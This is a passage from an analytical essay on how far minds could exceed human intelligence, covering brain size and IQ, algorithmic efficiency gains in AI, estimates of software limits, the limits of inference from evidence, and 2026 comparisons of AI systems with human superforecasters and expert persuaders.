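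A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in IQ (0.24²). Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average, or roughly 10 percent, scores 3.6 points higher on average. Among people with brains of the same size, the standard deviation of IQ would be 14.6 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. Size probably has some effect of its own, since James Lee and colleagues (2019) found that the sibling with the larger brain tends to score a little higher.

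Upbringing and schooling account for some of the other 94 percent, and brains of equal volume can differ in their hardware, so we can't credit all of it to better mental software. Natalia Goriounova and colleagues (2018) examined living tissue from brain surgery patients and found that those with higher IQs had neurons with larger branches. These neurons sustained fast signals better during repeated firing. Brain size is a weak guide to ability, but nobody has yet compared people whose brains do the same amount of computation.

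### A narrow human range or a wide one

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that differences in intelligence between people look large only to other humans and are very small by any absolute standard. His scale of intelligence puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, far above the chimpanzee and the mouse, because all human brains have nearly the same design.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the range is wide compared with the range of intelligence below it. Some people can barely do a given task, while others are world champions at it. In one year of the Putnam competition for mathematics students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. The physicist William Shockley reported in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones.

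Shockley's explanation of that gap helps reconcile the two positions. Publishing a paper takes several abilities, such as spotting a good problem, working on it competently and knowing when to stop, and a weakness in any of them can make the project fail. If output is the product of eight such abilities, someone 50 percent better at each produces 1.5⁸, or about 26 times, as much. Modest differences between brains can therefore lead to very large differences in results.

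AI Impacts prefers to measure the range of human ability by the effort needed to build a machine that crosses it. Chess programs took about forty years to improve from a rating of 1,300 to the world champion's 2,800, and Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the human range. These times suggest that the range is wide in those games, but they don't show how much of the progress came from better programs, because computers became far faster over the same period. AI Impacts also concedes that board games may be unusual.

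Neither side's evidence covers minds better than the best humans, and AI Impacts says that it does not address that question. But the range among humans does show that everyone else has room to improve at least to the level of the best.

### Why harmful mutations can produce the spread

Even if small differences between brains make some people much cleverer than others, it doesn't follow that a few more small changes would make someone cleverer still. AI Impacts explains that every generation acquires new mutations, most of those that matter do harm, and natural selection removes them only slowly. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would improve it.

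Suppose, as a simple model, that the average person carries four harmful mutations, each of which lowers IQ by 7.5 points. If the number of mutations varies by chance, its standard deviation is the square root of the average, or two, so IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. About one person in 55 (e⁻⁴) would have no harmful mutations. These people would score 30 points above average and would already have the best brain that the human design allows.

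Now suppose that the average person carries 100 harmful mutations, and each lowers their score by 1.5 points. The standard deviation is ten mutations, which is again 15 points. But a person with no harmful mutations would be 150 points above average, and the chance of having none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, so nobody would ever have come close. This population has the same spread as the previous one, but its best people are far below the ceiling instead of at it.

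Genetic studies support the version with many small effects, since they have linked thousands of variants to test scores or education, each with a tiny influence. The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014) calculated from such evidence that the best combination of variants might put someone about 100 standard deviations above average. His estimate relies on the strong assumption that effects which add up among ordinary people would keep adding up in a brain unlike any that has existed. Some of the variants probably work by making the brain larger or its neurons better, which would be gains in hardware.

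### What separates people from apes

The strongest argument that hardware matters most comes from comparing species. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that human thought came from a general increase in information capacity, the amount of information per second that a brain can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They think this increase came from more densely packed neurons in the cortex. They reject the many theories that trace human thought to one special ability, such as grammar or inferring what other people are thinking.

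If so, people should outperform other animals even on tasks that involve no language or social skill, and they do. In one kind of test, an animal sees three wooden objects and has to learn that food is always under the odd one out. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90 percent accuracy and chimpanzees took 2,208. Children aged three to five took 203, and six-year-olds took 96. Crows and their relatives perform about as well as monkeys on many tests, although their brains are small and laid out very differently. Their neurons are packed as densely as a monkey's.

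A larger capacity can also produce what look like new kinds of ability. Someone who hears "abbabbabb" can replace it with the rule "repeat abb", which is shorter than the sequence and predicts what comes next. Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model to find the shortest rule for every possible sequence. For very short sequences, no rule is shorter than the sequence, so even an ideal learner would memorise them. Rules became useful only when the learner could remember more than four or five items. An animal that can remember only three items would miss nearly all the structure in the world, however well it reasoned.

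If this theory is right, our ancestors became more intelligent mainly by gaining neurons, not by using them much better. This is some evidence that better ways of using neurons are hard to find, at least for evolution. A species can grow more neurons just by prolonging one stage of development before birth, but a new way of learning, like a better-arranged eye, might be impossible to reach in small steps.

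Cantlon and Piantadosi's own examples also include an improvement in software. Chimpanzees usually struggle to see that two pairs of objects are alike in that each pair consists of identical objects. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" do much better at this, with no more neurons than before. A token, like a human word, represents a relation as a single item, which leaves room in memory for comparing it with another relation.

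The difference in hardware is also fairly small, since people have only two to four times as many neurons as the other great apes. If a factor of four can separate a chimpanzee from a person, a method that made the same neurons do four times as much might matter a great deal. We can't tell from the theory whether such a method exists, and Cantlon and Piantadosi make no claim about why some people are smarter than others.

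### Better programs on old machines

Computers allow a cleaner test, because an old machine stays the same while programs improve. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second and narrowly beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about a ten-thousandth as many as Deep Blue. Its opponents were weaker than Kasparov, but its results corresponded to a rating of about 2,900.

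Michael Hippke (2020) simulated older computers by limiting how much a modern chess engine, Stockfish 8, could search. He concluded that an ordinary 1994 desktop computer running this engine could have beaten the world champion. Such a computer carried out about 10⁸ instructions a second. By Carlsmith's estimate, a brain does ten million times as much, so beating the best human at chess takes at most a ten-millionth of the brain's computation.

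The engine's developers used much more computation than that to improve it, but still less than a brain uses. By 2018 volunteers had lent Stockfish about 1,200 years of processor time for test games. At 10¹⁰ operations a second, this comes to 4 × 10²⁰ operations, while a brain does 10²⁴ in about thirty years. The engine's total leaves out the thinking of the programmers, who gave it ideas that a child has to learn from scratch.

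Chess is an unusually favorable comparison for computers because it has a few exact rules and rewards checking enormous numbers of positions, which neurons do badly. Most of the brain's 10¹⁵ operations are used for things like vision and balance, and a player can't redirect them to chess. A mind that could redirect them would have an advantage in any task that reduces to exact steps. But an advantage of seven orders of magnitude at chess doesn't imply an equally large advantage at understanding a conversation.

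Better methods have brought large gains in other fields too. The mathematician Martin Grötschel calculated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors made solving it 1,000 times faster, and better algorithms made it about a further 43,000 times faster. This is an extreme case. Katja Grace (2013) examined six fields, including chess and factoring large numbers, and found that better software had typically contributed 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware.

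### How quickly AI software improves

Learning is closer to what brains do than chess or production planning is. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020) found that training a neural network to recognise images as well as AlexNet, a 2012 program, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so better software alone made training about three times as efficient each year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that, separately from these efficiency gains, the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

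Programmers have also competed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips of a given type. Training took 45 minutes in May 2024 and less than three minutes in 2025, which is more than 15 times faster. Part of the speedup came from keeping the chips busier, which saves time without reducing the number of operations.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) finds that such gains from better algorithms depend on how much computation one has. Earlier estimates implied that software had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers tested the main innovations one by one in small models and added what others had reported, but they could account for a factor of less than 100. Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer, the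 design behind current language models, which saves far more computation in large models than in small ones.

These gains also started from a poor design. In 2012, AI researchers had only just got large neural networks to work, whereas brains have been under selection for hundreds of millions of years. The researchers' early successes are therefore weak evidence of how much anyone could improve on a brain.

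### The estimate of thirteen orders of magnitude

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, tried to estimate how much AI software could improve before reaching its limits. They measure improvement by the computation it saves, so learning the same thing with a tenth of the operations is an improvement of one order of magnitude. They call the result a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods.

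One estimate starts with the 10²⁴ operations a brain performs in about thirty years of learning. It assumes that OpenAI's GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would need 10²⁹ operations to train. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. The estimate then adds 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain itself, for a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

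Only the range of 4 to 12 orders of magnitude describes how much better than a human a mind could do with the same computation as a brain. The figure of thirteen, which people sometimes quote as the room for improvement above humans, includes the five orders of magnitude that AI would have to gain to learn as efficiently as a person.

The five now look like too many. Earlier versions of GPT each used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and Davidson and colleagues extended that pattern. GPT-5 broke the pattern and even used less training computation than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios'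 *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips.

We can roughly estimate the number of operations from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates that 3.7 million chips of this kind could do 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days. At that rate, 100,000 of them would do 1.4 × 10²⁷ in the same time. A longer run or busier chips could raise this severalfold, but probably not to 10²⁹. If the figure is about 10²⁷, the gap between GPT-6 and a human lifetime is three orders of magnitude instead of five, and the midpoint of the total falls from 13 to 11.

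Even the figure of three is rough. GPT-6 knows far more than any person, so its operations look more useful than the comparison assumes, but it may still be worse than people at other things. Neither point affects the range of 4 to 12.

### Where the 4 to 12 orders come from

Davidson and colleagues say that the brain is "severely undertrained", by which they mean that it has far more connections than its experience can make good use of. They don't show the calculation, but research on language models suggests one. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind fitted a formula to the errors that such models make:

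avoidable error = 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of adjustable connections and D is the number of pieces of text. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and at ten moments a second it has 10¹⁰ moments of experience in about thirty years. With those numbers, the first term of the formula is 0.007 and the second is 0.65, so almost all the avoidable error comes from having too little experience.

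If learning takes one operation per connection for each moment, the brain uses 10²⁴ operations. According to the formula, a network with 1.7 billion connections and 82 billion moments of experience would do equally well with 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, about 7,000 times fewer. That is nearly four orders of magnitude, the whole of the low estimate. However, the smaller network would need about 260 years of experience. It would save computation by using more evidence, so by the standard of the earlier sections it would be a less efficient learner than a person. The analogy is also weak, because a synapse may not work like a connection in a language model, and a moment of life contains much more than a piece of a word.

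The estimate also takes into account that people spend little of their lives on focused learning. A child who attends school for 1,000 hours a year for 13 years spends about an eighth of their waking hours before age 18 there. If only the lessons mattered, leaving out the rest would cut the hours needed by less than a factor of ten. Better lessons could save more, just as well-chosen questions shorten a game of Twenty Questions.

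The remaining gains would come from better algorithms, which are the hardest to quantify. Davidson and colleagues point out that evolution searches blindly, that a brain has to obey biological constraints, and that people can share what they know only through language. At 39 bits per second, the rate for speech given earlier, someone would have to talk nonstop for almost ten months to pass on the roughly one billion bits a person remembers. A mind that could copy knowledge directly would not have to relearn it.

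Davidson and Houlden (2025), who returned to the estimate in a later paper, got most of these figures by asking people to guess how large each gain could be. They lowered the top of the range from 12 orders of magnitude to 10, because 12 seemed extremely high and they might have counted some gains twice. Double counting is a risk because the argument about undertraining depends on more experience, while the argument about focused learning depends on less.

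### What such gains would mean

Turning the orders of magnitude back into time makes the range easier to judge:

| Orders of magnitude above the brain | Operations needed to learn what an adult knows | Time a brain takes to do that many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | about 30 years |
| 4 | 10²⁰ | 28 hours |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 10 seconds |
| 12 | 10¹² | a thousandth of a second |

The last row is very hard to believe. It would allow only 100 operations for each tenth of a second of the first thirty years of life. That is too few to process even a small picture, so the learner would have to rely on a tiny selection of what a person sees.

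Davidson and colleagues could still be right about large gains. A better algorithm might save little computation in reaching ordinary adult ability but a lot in going far beyond it, just as the transformer saves more in large models than in small ones. A mind with the full 10²⁴ operations might then do what a brain's methods would need 10²⁸ or 10³² operations to do. GPT-4 was trained with four orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-2, and also had better algorithms. GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a page in 2019, while GPT-4 passed law exams in 2023.

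Critics have a more specific objection to shortening childhood. Much of what children learn in their first years is how the world works: that objects fall, that people have intentions, that things still exist when out of sight. Evolution has had a very long time to make this early learning efficient, and better schools would do nothing to speed it up. If some fraction f of all learning can't be shortened and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

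1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If a tenth of learning time can't be shortened, making everything else 1,000 times faster speeds up learning as a whole by a factor of 9.9. However much the rest improves, the overall speedup stays below a factor of 10, or one order of magnitude.

This seems a strong objection to large gains from better lessons. It is weaker against the other parts of the estimate, because evolution was limited to neurons, and a mind with a different algorithm might need much less computation to learn from the same experience that objects fall. Selection also favored saving a child's time and energy more than reducing the number of operations. Four orders of magnitude above the brain is a reasonable guess on this evidence, if the mind can have more experience than a person gets. A guess of eight or more is based on little besides people's intuitions.

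### Faster parts and less energy

Two well-known arguments about the limits of minds concern hardware and don't affect these figures. One is that neurons are slow. They fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times. A copy of a brain that ran a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 32 seconds, but it would also do a million times as many operations a second (10²¹), so each thought would take as much computation as before.

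The other argument, based on energy, suggests small gains. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physics requires to erase one bit of information, allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues assume about ten erasures per operation, so the best possible conventional machine could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts does 5 × 10¹³ per joule, so it seems to use 600,000 times more energy than it has to.

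Jacob Cannell (2022) argued in *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* that this gap is mostly an illusion. The minimum applies to slow and unreliable erasures. Reliable operations take much more energy, and so does the constant signalling between parts of a brain. After allowing for both, Cannell concluded that the brain is close to the practical limit for a conventional computer. Critics accepted that wiring matters but disputed how much energy a signal must use, since some cables carry signals using far less energy than Cannell's model allows.

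If Cannell is right, engineers will find it hard to build a machine that does a brain's operations on much less power. That wouldn't show that the brain does the right operations. For example, a brain could waste almost no energy and still take a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers.

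## How much any mind could infer from the same observations

A mind can't work out something its observations don't bear on, however well it computes. People disagree about how tight this limit is. Some think a few ordinary pictures hold enough evidence to suggest the laws of physics. Others think that in fields such as political forecasting, trained people already extract nearly everything that can be learned from the available evidence.

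### Decoding an unknown physics from a few pictures

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues for the first view with a story. Stars start to brighten or dim, one each second, and people on Earth record each change as a bit. After about a month and a half they have a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each, for a total of 4,194,304 bits. That is half a megabyte, about the size of a small photograph.

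The people in the story infer a lot from it. They notice that two neighbouring cells differ in only 7 of their 32 bits. If bright and dim were equally common and the cells were unrelated, a match that close would happen about one time in a thousand. The pattern almost repeats every 16,384 bits, which reveals the width of the grid. After years of work, they have two theories left. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule. To catch theories that fit only the data they came from, scientists show talented students the first 32 rows and have them predict the other 224.

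Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are strong evidence against the cellular automaton hypothesis. The objects in the picture have moved slightly. A third grid shows how their motion changes, and by the fifth grid almost nothing is surprising.

Yudkowsky concludes that people waste nearly all the evidence their senses provide, and that even Einstein "did not come within a million light-years" of using it efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

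The story isn't evidence for this, because Yudkowsky decided that the puzzle had a solution and that people would find it. The people in it also have an average IQ of 140, and their whole world works on each picture for ten years, so they use far more computation than any one brain could. But the claim also rests on a mathematical argument about how much a mind can learn from one bit.

### The most that one bit can rule out

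Yudkowsky cites a limit on inference: nobody can expect one more bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose the hypotheses that predict a 1 have a combined probability of q, and the rest predict a 0. A 1 eliminates 1 − q of the probability and a 0 eliminates q, so the expected loss is

q × (1 − q) + (1 − q) × q = 2q(1 − q)

The expected loss of probability is largest when q is 0.5, where it equals one half. If q is 0.9, a 0 would eliminate 90 percent of the probability but would occur only one time in ten, and a 1 would eliminate only 10 percent, so the expected loss is 18 percent.

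Each bit can at most halve the number of possibilities, so a single grid of 4,194,304 bits could pick out one possibility among 2^4,194,304, a number with more than 1.2 million digits. Real pictures contain much less information than that because parts of them repeat. Yudkowsky also points out that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

Yudkowsky's standard for perfect inference is Solomonoff induction. It treats every computer program that could print the observations as a hypothesis. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit of length halves its weight. When an observation arrives, the method discards every program that printed something else, then predicts the next one by adding up the weights of the remaining programs. If a 20-bit program and a 30-bit program have both been right so far, the shorter one is 2¹⁰, or 1,024,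 times as probable.

Such a reasoner would make few mistakes. Suppose a 1,000-bit program would print everything a camera will ever record. The program's weight starts at 2^(−1000) and the reasoner never discards it, so the reasoner always gives the actual recording a probability of at least 2^(−1000). The reasoner's total surprise is therefore at most 1,000 bits, even over a billion frames. A real camera's recording would require a far longer program, because the program would have to specify every leaf and random speckle as well as the laws of physics.

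No machine can carry out Solomonoff induction, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. Yudkowsky would bet that no mind, however intelligent, will come close to matching it.

### What a falling apple can show

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied that no amount of intelligence could derive general relativity from a few frames of a falling apple. The blogger accepts that the first frames would be very informative. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, a superintelligence could work out that it was a solid three-dimensional object, and a third frame could reveal that it was speeding up. But later frames quickly become less informative, and the twenty-first frame of a steady fall adds almost nothing.

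Isaac Newton's theory of gravity holds that all masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other, so a viewer who had never heard of the Earth would have some reason to doubt the theory. The attraction is there, but it is tiny. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, Newton's formula gives

force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² = 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

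Dividing the gravitational force between the apples by one apple's mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal's post gives about a tenth of that, apparently because it leaves out the division. Alone in empty space, the apples would collide after about 30 hours, not the five days given in the post.

The correction hardly helps the superintelligence. At 30 frames a second, three frames span a fifteenth of a second, during which each apple moves 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres towards the other. If a pixel covers a millimetre, that is one 17-billionth of a pixel's width. Averaging reduces random error only by the square root of the number of measurements, so an observer who could place an apple to within one pixel would need about 3 × 10²⁰ clips to detect the movement.

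Even that many clips might not be enough. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the force of attraction. titotal notes that two apples side by side may also disturb the air in a way that pushes them slightly together. Averaging the clips wouldn't remove this error, because it would always point in the same direction.

Other laws of gravity would produce the same video. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance. If it weakened with the cube instead, but were equally strong at the apple's starting height, the apple's position after a one-metre fall would differ by about 26 nanometres, or roughly a forty-thousandth of a pixel.

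General relativity is also very hard to tell apart from Newton's theory. The classic evidence for it is that Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century further than Newton's theory predicts. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. titotal gives 38 arcseconds, which was Urbain Le Verrier's 1859 estimate, before others corrected it.) On a webcam with 1,000 columns of pixels and a 60-degree view, each column covers 216 arcseconds, so the extra turning adds up to a fifth of a pixel in a century. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, which is less than a hundredth of a pixel.

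Scientists detected such small effects by building equipment for the purpose. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between two objects on Earth using a 160-kilogram ball and a very sensitive balance, enclosed to keep out even slight draughts. titotal doubts that anyone could do such an experiment by accident.

titotal's post also includes a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from them. It later reveals that both are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity.

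### Thinking of a theory and having evidence for it

The two writers are partly discussing different things. Yudkowsky says only that a superintelligence would consider general relativity, perhaps as a less likely hypothesis than Newton's theory. titotal takes him to mean that it would give general relativity a fairly high probability.

On the weaker reading, Yudkowsky's claim is trivially true of Solomonoff induction, which assigns some probability to every computable theory before the first frame. But suppose the program for general relativity is 100 bits longer than one that makes things fall at a steadily increasing speed. The odds against general relativity then start at 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If both programs predict the same pixels, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds are still 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 after three thousand frames. An ideal reasoner would get the same ratio, so greater intelligence wouldn't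 help distinguish the two theories.

Thinking of a theory early is still useful, because it suggests what to measure next. One of titotal's alternative explanations is that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Einstein began working towards general relativity from a very similar idea, that a person in a closed room couldn't tell gravity from acceleration. A mind that followed this idea to its conclusion after three frames would know to measure the orbits of planets closely.

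Astronomers knew about Mercury's odd orbit for 56 years before Einstein explained it in 1915. Part of the delay came from physicists missing a conclusion they could already have drawn, as in the earlier examples, but they also needed discoveries about light made after 1859. So Yudkowsky is probably right that people were slow to use the evidence they had. But that evidence took generations of careful telescope measurements to collect, and nobody has calculated how much sooner an ideal reasoner could have explained the orbit.

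### Chaos and missing measurements

Prediction has another limit, because small errors grow in some systems. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) discusses the argument that this makes great intelligence less useful than it sounds. Weather forecasters, for example, can measure the air at only a limited number of places, and small errors about today's weather make the forecast worse for each later day.

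Suppose the errors double every two days:

error after t days = initial error × 2^(t/2)

If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once they have grown about a thousandfold (2¹⁰), it lasts 20 days. Extending it to 40 days requires an initial error a thousand times smaller. If forecasters can reduce the error only by averaging independent measurements, they need a million times as many measurements. An ideal observer with the same instruments would face the same limit, because it couldn't reconstruct gusts that the instruments missed.

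Sotala expects similar limits on predicting how societies behave, but points out that people may still be far from reaching them. A forecaster who can predict the weather five days ahead cannot tell from the formula whether the best possible forecast would reach six days or twenty.

### What expertise shows is attainable

To find out how much better a mind might do, Sotala looks at how people become experts. The psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire in a one-storey house. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot for a small kitchen fire, yet the fire was strangely quiet. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The main fire was in a basement no one knew about. The lieutenant at first attributed the decision to extrasensory perception.

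A new recruit in the same room would have felt the same heat and heard the same silence without learning anything from them. The lieutenant knew what an ordinary kitchen fire was like, so even small differences from one were evidence. This is only one anecdote, and people are more likely to retell hunches that turn out to be right. But it illustrates how much more a person can infer from the same observations with a better prior.

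Expertise doesn't develop in every job. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau (1992) of occupations in which researchers agree that experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, chess masters, test pilots, accountants and livestock judges do well. Clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers do badly. Shanteau found that people in the first group tend to face the same kind of task repeatedly and find out quickly whether they were right.

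Experts in the second group might do badly because human behaviour is unpredictable, in which case no mind could do much better. But formulas given the same files beat clinicians and bail judges, so those experts, at least, could have done better. Poor feedback therefore explains some of their errors. Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits but that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

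### The claim that forecasters are near the ceiling

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the opposite view in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which Alexander (2026) quotes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. They think AI can far outperform people at few real-world tasks, as it does at chess. In many others, they argue, most of the remaining error comes from chance, and people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

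The Brier score described earlier shows why a ceiling of this kind is hard to locate. Let p be the best probability that anyone could give an event from the available evidence, and q the probability that a forecaster gives it. The forecaster's expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the part of the score that is due to chance. If an event's true probability, p, is 70 percent, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21, and one who says 60 percent averages 0.22. Chance accounts for 0.21 of each score, so a forecaster can be ten percentage points off and still score nearly as well as possible. Nobody knows p for an election, though, so researchers can't subtract the part due to chance. They can only check whether any forecaster does better than the best people.

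### AI and expert forecasters in 2026

In 2026, AI systems matched the best human forecasters or came very close. In tests from late 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, still outperformed the best language model by 0.017 Brier points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026.

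AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions from prediction markets, Cassi's system ranked slightly higher than the superforecasters' median forecast.

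The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions from the AI systems, so the institute had to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were being compared with people who had stopped taking part two years earlier. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute admits that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

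Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters could see the market's price. *The copier line* (2026) compared 527 human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench with someone who simply copied that price. Of these, 442 did worse than the copier, and none of the others was demonstrably better. Similar scores on these questions may therefore mean only that people and machines both stayed close to the market price.

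Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions at the same time without seeing each other's answers. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

so a score below zero means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages so far:

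| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22 percent more probability than the bots did, such as 61 percent instead of 50. By the summer of 2026 the difference was about a quarter of 1 percent, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

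These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far, since no AI has clearly outperformed the best human teams at this kind of forecasting. But the results would look the same if the bots were now passing the human level and still improving. The change between spring and summer was too small to show which is happening. Alexander expects to have a good idea within a year and thinks the evidence should be decisive within two.

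The Metaculus results contain some evidence that the professionals are below the ceiling. If both teams used all the available evidence perfectly, they would give every event the same probability and tie on every question. In the spring, though, the professionals won 64 percent of the 99 questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The reported uncertainty implies that scores on single questions typically varied by about 18 points, roughly the difference when one team says 60 percent and the other says 50. At least one team must have missed something on many of the questions. The loss of accuracy may be small, because being five percentage points off worsens a forecaster's Brier score by only 0.0025 on average.

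Forecasts about AI itself fell further short of what the evidence allowed. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous math problems, before the end of the year. An OpenAI system solved one in September. Chance can explain one such miss, but chance errors should fall in both directions, so repeated misses in the same direction suggest that forecasters could have corrected for them.

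AI systems may also be catching up by gathering more evidence rather than by reasoning better from the same evidence. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he once doubted that language models could compete with skilled forecasters and now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. He says the system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. People often rely on judgement because they don't have time to look up how often similar events have happened, and a machine can look up nearly all of that information. If AI systems are catching up this way, human forecasters are limited partly by the slow reading speed described earlier.

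AI has not caught up on every type of question. Alexander reports that in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers he spoke to thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

*I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) found that Samaya's AI system was more accurate than analysts' estimates of quarterly earnings 40 times out of 50. If the 50 cases were independent, a system only as good as the analysts would do this well about once in 80,000 tries. But companies often steer analysts towards estimates they can beat. If three quarters of companies report better earnings than analysts expect, always guessing very slightly above the analysts' estimates would be more accurate about 37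 times in 50. Samaya's system may understand companies better than some analysts do, but the result is better evidence that published estimates are too low.

### AI and expert persuaders

The evidence on persuasion gives less support to the idea that human performance is the limit. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, had practised for hours, and were competing for bonuses of £1,000.

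The researchers then let the experts practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at key moments, but the experts still lost. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, the coached experts tied with it. The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster, so expert persuaders may be limited more by how quickly they can find and type information than by what they know how to say.

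In the last experiment, the AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children. That makes it hard to argue that people are close to the limit of what a conversation can achieve. The result doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because they wrote about persuading people to act against their own interests, and donors may be glad they gave.

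In a later experiment (Cheung, 2026, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*), participants made similar decisions about donations whether they talked to a chatbot, talked to another person or received no advice. Yet they rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the chatbots gave more facts and reasons. Advisers may have less effect than fundraisers because they don't all push in the same direction. The result also shows that people can find an argument convincing without acting on it.

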